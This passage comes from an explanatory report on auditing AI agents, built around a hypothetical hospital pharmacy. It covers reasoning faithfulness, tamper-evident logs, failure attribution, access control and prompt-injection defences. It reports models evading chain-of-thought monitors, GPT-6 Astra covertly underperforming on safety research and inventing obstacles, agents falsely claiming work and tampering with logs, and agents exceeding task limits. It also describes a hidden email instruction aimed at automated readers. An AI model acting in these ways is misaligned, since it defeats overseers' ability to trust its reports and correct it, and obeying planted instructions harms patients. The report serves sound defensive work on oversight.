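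The number of real flaws among the 617 findings is also uncertain. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its extensions, so the proportion may differ for the six projects, but the result shows that a raw count can far exceed the number of real flaws.

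Members of the same research team built the scanner, and none of the six projects is a commercial product or a hospital system. Nian and colleagues also haven't carried out a complete audit of any agent in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat more direct evidence in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' actions and evidence. They found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering. However, they selected the works by following citations rather than searching systematically, so they may have missed systems that keep such records.

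### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

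The auditability principle overlaps with the conditions for recoverable actions, coverage of the whole run and intact evidence. Identifying which agent acted, and on whose behalf, comes under a separate principle of traceable identity. The auditability principle has no equivalent of an undecidable verdict and sets no measures, so a hospital could follow it in good faith and still leave out the approval field. But unlike *Auditable Agents*, it divides up the work. Developers build the logging, the organisations that use agents protect the logs and set up alerts, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps those agents' records consistent.

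The two documents differ most on what to record. Nian and colleagues want a record of actions that matter to policy, such as tool calls and approvals, and explicitly exclude the model's internal states. Bengio and colleagues also advise developers to log "reasoning traces", including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the documents it retrieved influenced its decisions. This advice is useful only if the reasoning an agent writes down at least partly reflects why it acts.

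### What faithful reasoning would require

A "chain of thought" is the reasoning that a "thinking" model writes before it answers or calls a tool. It is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), it can be unfaithful by containing reasons that are not the model's real ones or by leaving out something that affected the answer.

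*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns the idea into three requirements. In the pharmacy, the reasoning would be sufficient if it determined the dose, so that reading it made the dose easier to predict. It would be complete if it included everything in the patient's record that affected the dose. It would be necessary if changing the reasoning changed the dose. Reasoning that fails the last requirement may be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

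Reasoning can be readable without meeting any of these requirements. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models continued to generate reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, and evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Reasoning is therefore more likely to be faithful for a hard calculation with many intermediate results than for a simple decision to close a query.

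Even faithful reasoning would not show that a decision was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Faithful reasoning would include the invented weight of 70 kg that caused the order for 350 mg, but an auditor would still have to check the patient's record to learn that nothing supported that weight.

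### How often stated reasoning leaves out the cause

To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

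*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), also citing Chen and colleagues, puts the rate at less than 20%. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for using the hint during training. The models used it more but acknowledged it in fewer than 2% of cases.

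Young extended the test to 12 models whose developers have published the trained parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did. A hospital therefore cannot assume that one model's reasoning is as complete as another's.

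Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. They acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. A hospital agent will often read senior doctors' opinions, and if it behaves the same way, its reasoning may not mention that one of those opinions swayed it.

Judging whether a text acknowledges a hint is difficult. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from pharmacy work, so a hospital cannot use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent would leave out a cause.

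The hospital can check for a planted instruction by rerunning the order with and without the suspect document. This gives better evidence of what caused the order than the agent's own explanation, but it requires a record of everything the model received and continued access to the same version of the model.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

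Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports figures from the model's system card, where OpenAI publishes its test results. OpenAI instructed models to alter their reasoning in particular ways and counted how often they succeeded. For reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained tool calls but no written reasoning, so an auditor would have only the record of actions to examine.

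OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no evidence that the model hides coded messages in ordinary text. The Reuters article *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra also has more trouble concealing its reasoning on harder problems.

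A later finding weakens the reassurance about artificial tests. When OpenAI's researchers gave Astra safety research, they noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up test with otherwise matched tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that in most of the original sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Nobody had told the model to hide anything. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

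The trend seems likely to continue. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They base this on two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Some outside experts also worry about new model designs that do more of the work without producing text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they fear that other companies will copy such a design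 and take it further, until people cannot read any of a model's reasoning.

### Why record the reasoning anyway

Models often write their plans plainly in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a programming task. A second model could flag the cheating by reading this reasoning, and it did better with the full reasoning than with the actions alone, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*.

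Reasoning transcripts have also helped investigators after real incidents. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-led the independent inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, wrote that a lack of these transcripts would have greatly hampered it, as Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. An action log alone would not have shown whether the model had misunderstood or disregarded those limits. In the pharmacy, such evidence could help distinguish a badly stated objective from a loophole that the agent knowingly used.

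An incriminating statement in an agent's reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose one in ten closed queries is a false closure, and the agent mentions the deadline as a reason in 40% of false closures and 1% of proper ones. These figures are invented, though 40% is close to the lowest rate in Young's study. If the agent mentions the deadline, the chance that the closure is false rises from 10% to 82%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 6%. An auditor can therefore use the reasoning to decide which closures to examine first, but should not clear a closure because its reasoning contains nothing incriminating.

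Recording an agent's reasoning is safer than training on it. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model often still cheated but stopped revealing its intention. OpenAI therefore advised developers against applying strong training pressure to the content of a model's reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" source of evidence. If a hospital sent its audit findings back to the developer as training data, the agent's future reasoning could become less informative.

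A hospital may also never receive the agent's original reasoning. OpenAI has suggested that developers who do not want to show it to users could have another model summarise it or remove unsuitable content. The hospital's log would then contain the second model's version. If that version did not mention the deadline, an auditor could not tell whether it was missing from the original reasoning or the second model had left it out.

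## How an audit record is made and protected

An audit record consists of entries that software writes as events happen, such as when the agent searches a patient's record or the dispensing system releases a dose. An investigator who wants to know why the 42 kg woman received 465 mg needs entries that contain the right facts and a way to tell whether anyone has changed them.

### What one entry has to hold

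An invented entry for the moment when the pharmacy agent sent her order might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 10:42:07, by the dispensing system's clock |
| Agent and version | Pharmacy agent 2.3, model release 14, instruction file 9 |
| User | Doctor 2207, who requested the antibiotic |
| Tool | Send order |
| Arguments | Order 5518, patient 80417, antibiotic, 465 mg |
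| Data sources | Weight entry 1193 (93 kg); drug reference, edition 12 (5 mg per kg) |
| Rule applied | A pharmacist must approve every order before the agent sends it (version 4): met |
| Approval | Number 702, by pharmacist 118 at 10:41:50, used once |
| Result | Accepted, dose released at 10:42:09 |

The data sources field shows that the agent copied the 93 kg from an entry in the patient's record, so investigators can next look at who typed that entry. If the agent had invented the weight, the field would list no such entry. The version numbers let the hospital rerun the order on the same agent, if the supplier still has that model.

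All the times should come from one clock, or from clocks that the hospital keeps synchronized. If the pharmacist's workstation ran 20 seconds fast, it would log her approval at 10:42:10, three seconds after the agent sent the order, and a properly approved order would look like a violation.

The approval needs its own number and a count of its uses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which an agent that retried a task or resumed after a crash could carry out a single approved action several times. In the pharmacy, the patient might receive two doses on one approval, and both would look valid in a log that recorded only "approved". The approval should also identify exactly what was on the pharmacist's screen. Otherwise nobody can tell whether she ignored a warning about the weight or never saw one because the agent had closed the query.

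The table combines facts from before and after the order was sent. In practice, the software would write one entry for the request and another for the result, so that a crash between them leaves a record of the request without a result.

### The hash chain

A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a fingerprint of 256 bits. Changing a single character of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

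In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, reduces each entry to one number. Its H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 5.

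| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent finds a weight of 93 kg | 31 × 5 + 93 = 248 | 248 |
| 2. The agent drafts a dose of 465 mg | 31 × 248 + 465 = 8,153 | 177 |
| 3. Pharmacist 118 approves | 31 × 177 + 118 = 5,605 | 620 |

Suppose somebody changes the dose in entry 2 from 465 to 210 after the patient falls ill. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 248 + 210 = 7,898, which leaves a remainder of 919 instead of the stored fingerprint, 177. If the forger also replaces 177 with 919, the fingerprint of entry 3 no longer matches, because 31 × 919 + 118 = 28,607 leaves 691 instead of 620. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log.

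The toy function is far too weak for real use. A dose of 1,462 would leave the same remainder as 465, because the two differ by exactly 997. SHA-256 makes such matches impractical to find, but a forger can still change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The pharmacy writes about 40,000 entries a day, and a program could recalculate a day's fingerprints almost at once. Only someone who already holds one of the original fingerprints that were replaced can therefore use the chain to detect a thorough forgery.

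Several other problems leave the chain intact:

| Problem | Why the chain still checks out | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A false entry at the start, such as a doctor's reply that never came | The software fingerprints whatever it receives | The messaging system's own log |
| An event that nobody logged | The chain links only the entries that exist | A count of orders in the dispensing system |
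| A cut-off tail, such as a log that stops after entry 2 | 248 and 177 still fit | An outside copy of 620 |
| A full rewrite from the altered entry onwards | Anyone can calculate H | An outside copy of 620, or signatures |

### Signatures and outside copies

The dispensing system adds a digital signature to each entry using a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an intruder who can edit the database can recalculate the fingerprints but cannot sign them. The signature identifies the system that wrote an entry, but the entry may still be wrong.

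Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. Even signatures, the highest level, don't fully protect a record, because an administrator with access to the private key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. When a patient has been harmed, the hospital that runs the log may have the most to gain from rewriting it.

To deal with this, the hospital could send a copy of its latest fingerprint every hour to an auditor or a regulator, who would need no access to the patients' records. If the hospital later presents a log that produces 691 at that point instead of the 620 it sent, somebody has changed the log. Each copy protects only earlier entries, so an insider could still rewrite or delete those added since the last copy, up to about 1,700 in an average hour. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called Agent Flight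 Recorder that groups entries into batches and can publish one fingerprint per batch on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

Keeping an audit record adds little delay compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Agent Flight Recorder added about 48 microseconds per event. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed hash chain.

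### Who should write the log

Three accounts of the pharmacy order could exist. The agent may report that it sent the order, the harness (the code that runs between the model's outputs) may log the tool call, and the dispensing system may log the order's arrival.

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did, because it comes from the model whose conduct is in question. Agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened, and Replit's agent gave false information about the damage it had done. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as "just a claim". Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound regardless.

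The harness's log is better because ordinary code writes it, whatever the model outputs. But the harness can log only what passes through it. For example, if an agent finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to the dispensing system directly, the harness has no entry for any order it places there.

The dispensing system receives every order, whichever route it took. If its log has 1,003 orders for a day and the harness's log has 1,000, three orders did not come through the harness. But the dispensing system has no record of the patient's weight or the closed query, so the hospital needs both logs, with the same order number in each.

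Neither log is safe if the agent can write to it. Agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with logs, and an agent with an administrator's password could alter the dispensing system's log as easily as it could alter an order. The hospital should therefore copy entries immediately to storage that the agent has no credentials for.

The receiving system's log also has to be kept for longer than it takes to discover an incident. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete such logs after 90 days, so the companies could have lost their evidence before they knew they needed it.

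### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even in a log that has not been altered, it is difficult to find the mistake that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer research questions. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the attempt succeed. The labelling took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

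Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, with 14.2% correct, only slightly better than the 11.6% expected from picking a step at random. All three figures are averages over four test conditions.

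All three methods did worse on long logs, finding almost none of the decisive steps in runs of 93 to 130 steps. An approximate answer is easier to get. In the logs of one hand-built system, reading the whole log came within five steps of the decisive step in 43% of cases. But for a pharmacy order with 40 entries, a window of five steps either side covers more than a quarter of the run.

These results come from older models, and later methods have improved on them. DeFA, a 2026 method, traces a failure backwards through the steps that depended on one another. Shah and Kathrotia report that it was more accurate on Who&When than the methods its developers compared it with, but they give no figures. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, lists 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its final action.

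The benchmark also assumes that an agent made the decisive mistake. In the pharmacy, a nurse made the earliest mistake when she entered pounds as kilograms, and no search of the agent's steps would find it. Other audit questions are much simpler than those in Who&When. Checking whether a pharmacist approved order 5518 takes a single lookup if somebody recorded the approval.

### What existing agent logs leave out

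Published agent logs rarely include approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs from three security benchmarks with MonPoly, a program that tests a sequence of events against formal rules. The paper's five general rules all required an approval or similar step before a risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending files out.

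On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o agents (70.1%) and 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved, whether the user or an attacker had wanted it. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, which a list of risky words would have matched.

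None of the logs in the three benchmarks had timestamps, so a program cannot use them to check any rule with a time limit.

The approvals are missing partly because the benchmarks have no human approver, so there are no approvals to log. Hospital logs may contain more of them. But developers who test their monitoring software on these benchmarks cannot tell whether it would recognise a proper approval.

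More detail in an audit record helps only if it is trustworthy. Some of Kekatos and colleagues' stricter rules checked where a value came from, for example whether a payee's details had appeared earlier in the run. These rules were better at separating attacks from ordinary work until the researchers planted one line of text giving a false origin. With that line in place, a simple check missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that returned it stopped this attack without reducing detection. In the pharmacy, a letter containing the words "93 kg, confirmed on the ward scale" should not count as a ward measurement. The software should fill in the data-source field itself, from the search that returned the weight.

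### Recording what the agent's software moves around

A log of tool calls also misses changes that happen between calls. Shah and Kathrotia's design adds an entry whenever the harness moves information from one place to another. It covers eight kinds of transfer, including reading a document, writing to the agent's long-term memory, passing work to another agent and restoring an earlier state after an error.

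When the running text grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose a pharmacist has told the agent to hold any order with two conflicting weights, and the summary omits this instruction. If the agent then sends such an order, a log of tool calls will contain no sign of the lost instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Their design records which constraints were present before each compaction and which the summary kept.

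Undoing a mistake can also be incomplete, because a model's server may keep its processed version of text that the harness has deleted. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Their record links each restored state to the server's stored version, if the supplier reveals it.

To test the design, they ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted a fault in half of them:

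| Record | Faulty runs detected | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing format (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Full record of transfers | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Full record without the links between inputs and outputs | Not reported | 48.3% |

These results are much better than those on Who&When, but the comparison is unfair because Shah and Kathrotia tested their record with their own software and chose six types of fault that it was built to expose. The drop to 48.3% is more informative, because it suggests that the data-source field contributes more to an investigation than any other part they removed from the record.

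Entries averaged 524 bytes. At 40,000 entries a day, the pharmacy would store about 21 megabytes daily, or under eight gigabytes a year. The full texts take up more space and contain personal data, so the design keeps them in a separate store with restricted access and puts only their fingerprints in the entries.

Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator cannot rewrite the log. It also has no solution for an agent that acts through an unlogged channel or an attacker who floods the log with events.

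### Records across several agents and firms

The hospital may run the dispensing system while one supplier hosts the agent and another provides the patient-record software. Each then holds part of the evidence. Their logs can be matched only if every request carries a number that all three record.

The same applies when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the pharmacy agent has a second agent check for drug interactions, and the second agent queries an outside database. A log of the query alone won't show that the pharmacy agent requested the check. The entry for the handover needs to include the task, the permissions passed with it and the answer returned. Even Aegis records the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of requests behind it.

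An investigation may also need to cover what happened before the agent ran. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical health system whose note-drafting assistant comes under suspicion after abnormal test results are repeatedly followed up late. The safety team has to find out which version each clinic was using, how the assistant's instructions had changed, and who approved expanding its use from a few clinics to many. The answers are scattered across the vendor's documents, software settings and emails.

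Ojewale and colleagues propose a tamper-evident record of the model's whole history, in which each approval or waiver has its own entry that includes the reasons for it. They have published software to show that this is feasible. Their record covers events such as training runs and releases, but not an agent's individual tool calls. A hospital would need both kinds of record, and the version number in the pharmacy entry would connect them.

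Suppliers may be reluctant to share their part of the audit record because a full log can reveal trade secrets or other customers' data. The agent's transcript usually stays with whoever hosts the agent. A hospital that wants access to these records after an incident should write that into the contract beforehand.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example when somebody pastes it into an email. For such cases, *Auditable Agents* relies on a word-pattern method that Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of its possible next words. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against every key, and marks a change of author where the best-matching key changes.

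The new method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Existing watermarking methods with a separate key for each agent assigned 74% to 84% correctly, so the new method's advantage over them was modest. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, working from the text alone, assigned at most about 32% correctly.

Knowing who wrote a passage is not the same as knowing who caused a failure. To test the latter, the researchers used Who&When and gave a model the reconstructed transcript:

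| Transcript | Right agent blamed, with tracing | Without tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33.1% to 54.2% | 35.2% to 54.3% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 35.3% to 37.0% | 24.5% to 33.5% |
| Agents' names removed | 21.5% to 24.5% | 0% to 4.2% |

The ranges cover the three ways of reading a log that Zhang and colleagues tested. Even with tracing, removing the names cut accuracy by between a third and more than half. Without tracing, the scores on complete transcripts match those Zhang and colleagues published for one part of the benchmark, where naming an agent at random is right 29.1% of the time. If both tests used that part, an auditor with a list of the agents would have done better by guessing at random than by using the reconstructed names.

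The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Every agent must cooperate and the auditor must hold the keys, so a hospital that rents its model would need the supplier to build the method in. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers did not test whether somebody could forge it. A ten-word medication order probably contains too little text for the pattern to be detected.

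## Which data an agent may read, use and pass on

An audit record can show which weight or letter the pharmacy agent used for an order. Whether the agent should have had access to it depends on data governance, the rules on who may read, use, move, keep and delete which data, and for what purpose.

### The questions data governance answers

For patients' body weights, the hypothetical hospital might set these rules:

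| Question | Invented rule for body weights |
|---|---|
| Who? | The pharmacy agent, when it works for a doctor or pharmacist who is treating the patient |
| Which data? | The latest weight and its date |
| For what purpose? | Calculating a dose, but not billing or research |
| Where? | On the hospital's own servers |
| How long? | The agent discards the weight once the order is complete, and the patient's record and the audit record keep it |

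Data security uses measures such as passwords and encryption to keep out the people and programs that these rules exclude. Data quality is how accurate, complete and recent the data are for a given use. Governance, security and quality can each fail without the other two failing. When the nurse's entry of 93 kg led to an overdose, the database was secure and the agent was allowed to read the entry, but the entry was wrong. If the hospital sold patients' accurate, encrypted weights to an advertiser, only its governance would have failed.

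In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on AI agents to its technical standard for government bodies. The addendum bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security are all fit for the agent's level of autonomy. Tying these checks to autonomy makes sense because a person entering an order by hand might notice an odd weight, and that chance is lost when an agent sends orders without approval.

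### How poor data becomes a safety problem

Whether data is good enough depends on its use. A patient's weight from last year is good enough for deciding how many reinforced beds to buy, but it could be dangerous for calculating a dose. An agent may apply a figure collected for one use to another without anyone having to look at it first.

CISA and its partners say that poor data can reduce safety in industrial plants. Sensor readings from scattered sites are hard to convert to a common form, and older equipment often stores them in outdated or proprietary formats. Even accurate readings may make a poor dataset, because dangerous conditions are rare and a plant's records contain few examples of them. A model trained on those records may be least reliable when an error could injure someone. CISA and its partners therefore want experienced operators to help select the data.

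### Why rules for people and fixed programs fit agents badly

Hospitals usually give doctors and nurses access to many records and rely on training, professional duty and the threat of dismissal to prevent misuse. A reviewer can read a fixed program's code and approve each data transfer once. An agent has wide access, as a nurse does, but it has no professional licence that it could lose for misusing data, and a reviewer cannot list its transfers in advance.

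An agent can also reveal private information by combining sources that nobody considered together. Suppose one hospital list links bed numbers to medicines, and another, kept for visitors, links bed numbers to patients' names. An agent that reads both to answer a question about a delivery could reveal that a named patient takes HIV medication, although neither list shows this alone.

Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes for later runs. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which software merged old notes to save space. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, a note kept its claim but lost the limits on its use. In the pharmacy, "Dr Lee says to skip the weight check for this patient until Friday" might become "the weight check can be skipped". Labelling each note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

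An agent's notes can also go out of date, for example when a doctor rules out an allergy recorded earlier. In other tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents that only ever added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to define what an agent's memory may contain, where it is hosted, how long entries last and how staff can inspect and delete them.

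### Borrowed authority and least privilege

An agent needs credentials to open a patient's record. If it uses the doctor's password, the log records the agent's actions as the doctor's. Many organisations therefore give the agent its own account. Because the agent serves many users, they often give that account access to everything any of those users might need.

The agent then has broader access rights than some of its users. Suppose a receptionist at the hypothetical hospital, who may see appointments but not prescriptions, asks the agent why a patient's visits take so long. The agent opens the record and replies that the patient comes to collect methadone. It discloses the prescription even though nobody stole a password and the record system identified the agent correctly.

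A user who lacks a permission may get an agent that has it to act for them, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate it with a fictional agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. In such cases the audit log can look normal, because it attributes the action to a trusted agent.

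To stop an agent from giving users data they may not read themselves, a record system can limit each request to what both the agent and the user may do. If an agent may read appointments and prescriptions but the receptionist using it may read only appointments, the agent may read only appointments when acting for her. This works only if every request identifies both the agent and the user.

When a doctor requests an antibiotic, the hospital's identity service could issue a delegated credential, a digital token that names the doctor, the agent, the patient and the permitted actions, and that expires after ten minutes. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. In a hospital with 200,000 patients, someone who stole the token could read one patient's record for at most ten minutes, whereas a stolen permanent credential would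 expose all 200,000 records.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, refusing any agent not on a central register, and checking permissions at every request. An agent that checks permissions only at startup could keep acting for a doctor after the hospital has withdrawn that doctor's access.

Least privilege reduces safety if the hospital defines what the agent "needs" too narrowly. An agent that can read only the latest weight cannot read the dietitian's letter that gives 42 kg instead of 93 kg. The invented rule for body weights above has this flaw. To fix it, the hospital could let a separate program read all the weights and report to the agent only whether they conflict.

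### Prompt injection as a data problem

Even an agent with minimal access can misuse it. To do its job, the pharmacy agent must read letters from outside the hospital and send messages. A letter may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

The weakness arises because the doctor's request, the hospital's standing instructions and the letter all reach the language model as one running text. Software can mark where the letter begins and ends, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the letter as information rather than instructions. Conventional database software avoids a similar problem by sending commands and values separately, but language models have no equally strict separation.

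Filtering out everything that sounds like an instruction would not work in a hospital, because legitimate letters contain many instructions. A clinic should write things like "Stop the ibuprofen and check potassium on Friday." Because this advice comes from the clinic, the agent should report it to a doctor rather than obey it, however it is worded.

Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, or mark and filter outside text before a model reads it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such defences generally depend on learned behaviour and provide no hard guarantee. They tested five models on 949 attacks each, with no protection outside the model. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

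All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, which by the rule of three implies a success rate below about 0.3%. But that bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading the result as immunity, citing a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

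### Labels that travel with the data

With information-flow control, ordinary software, rather than the model, decides what the agent may do with data. The software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and blocks forbidden combinations. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version developed at Microsoft for AI agents.

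Suppose a doctor asks the pharmacy agent to compare a patient's record with a letter that an outside clinic emailed, and to send the pharmacist a summary. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the email for automated readers to forward the record to an outside address.

The tools that fetch the data attach two labels, one for its source and one for its sensitivity, here a list of permitted readers:

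| Data | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | Trusted | Doctor, pharmacist, ward nurse |
| Email | Untrusted | Doctor, pharmacist, outside clinic |
| Anything based on both | Untrusted | Doctor, pharmacist |

The last row shows how labels combine. A result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. A model's output receives the combined label of its entire input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced it.

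Before the agent uses a tool, the software checks the labels against two rules:

- The agent may take an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people on its list of readers.

Forwarding the record to the outside address would break both rules. Unfortunately, sending the summary to the pharmacist would also break the rule about decisions, because everything the agent generates after reading the email counts as untrusted.

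FIDES solves this by storing the email out of sight of the model that plans the work and giving that model only a placeholder name, such as "letter 1". The planning model can use the doctor's request alone to plan to have letter 1 compared with the record and the result sent to the pharmacist. A separate model with no tools reads the email and writes the summary, which goes to the pharmacist without passing through the planning model. The hidden line in the email may corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

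Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what the letter contains, such as when it may have to question the order because the letter mentions a penicillin allergy. The hospital can then restrict the separate model to answering "yes" or "no" and let that answer influence the plan, because one word is too short to carry an instruction to forward a record. An attacker or a hallucination could still cause a false "no", which could kill a patient with an allergy.

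The "trusted" label also describes an entry's source, not its accuracy, so the nurse's 93 kg would still be labelled "trusted" when it reached the order. The rules control what data an agent sends, but not what outsiders can infer from its actions. If the agent contacts an HIV clinic's booking system only for patients who have tested positive, the contact itself reveals the result.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

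Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Its 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The completion rates below are averages over those four areas without attacks, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged:

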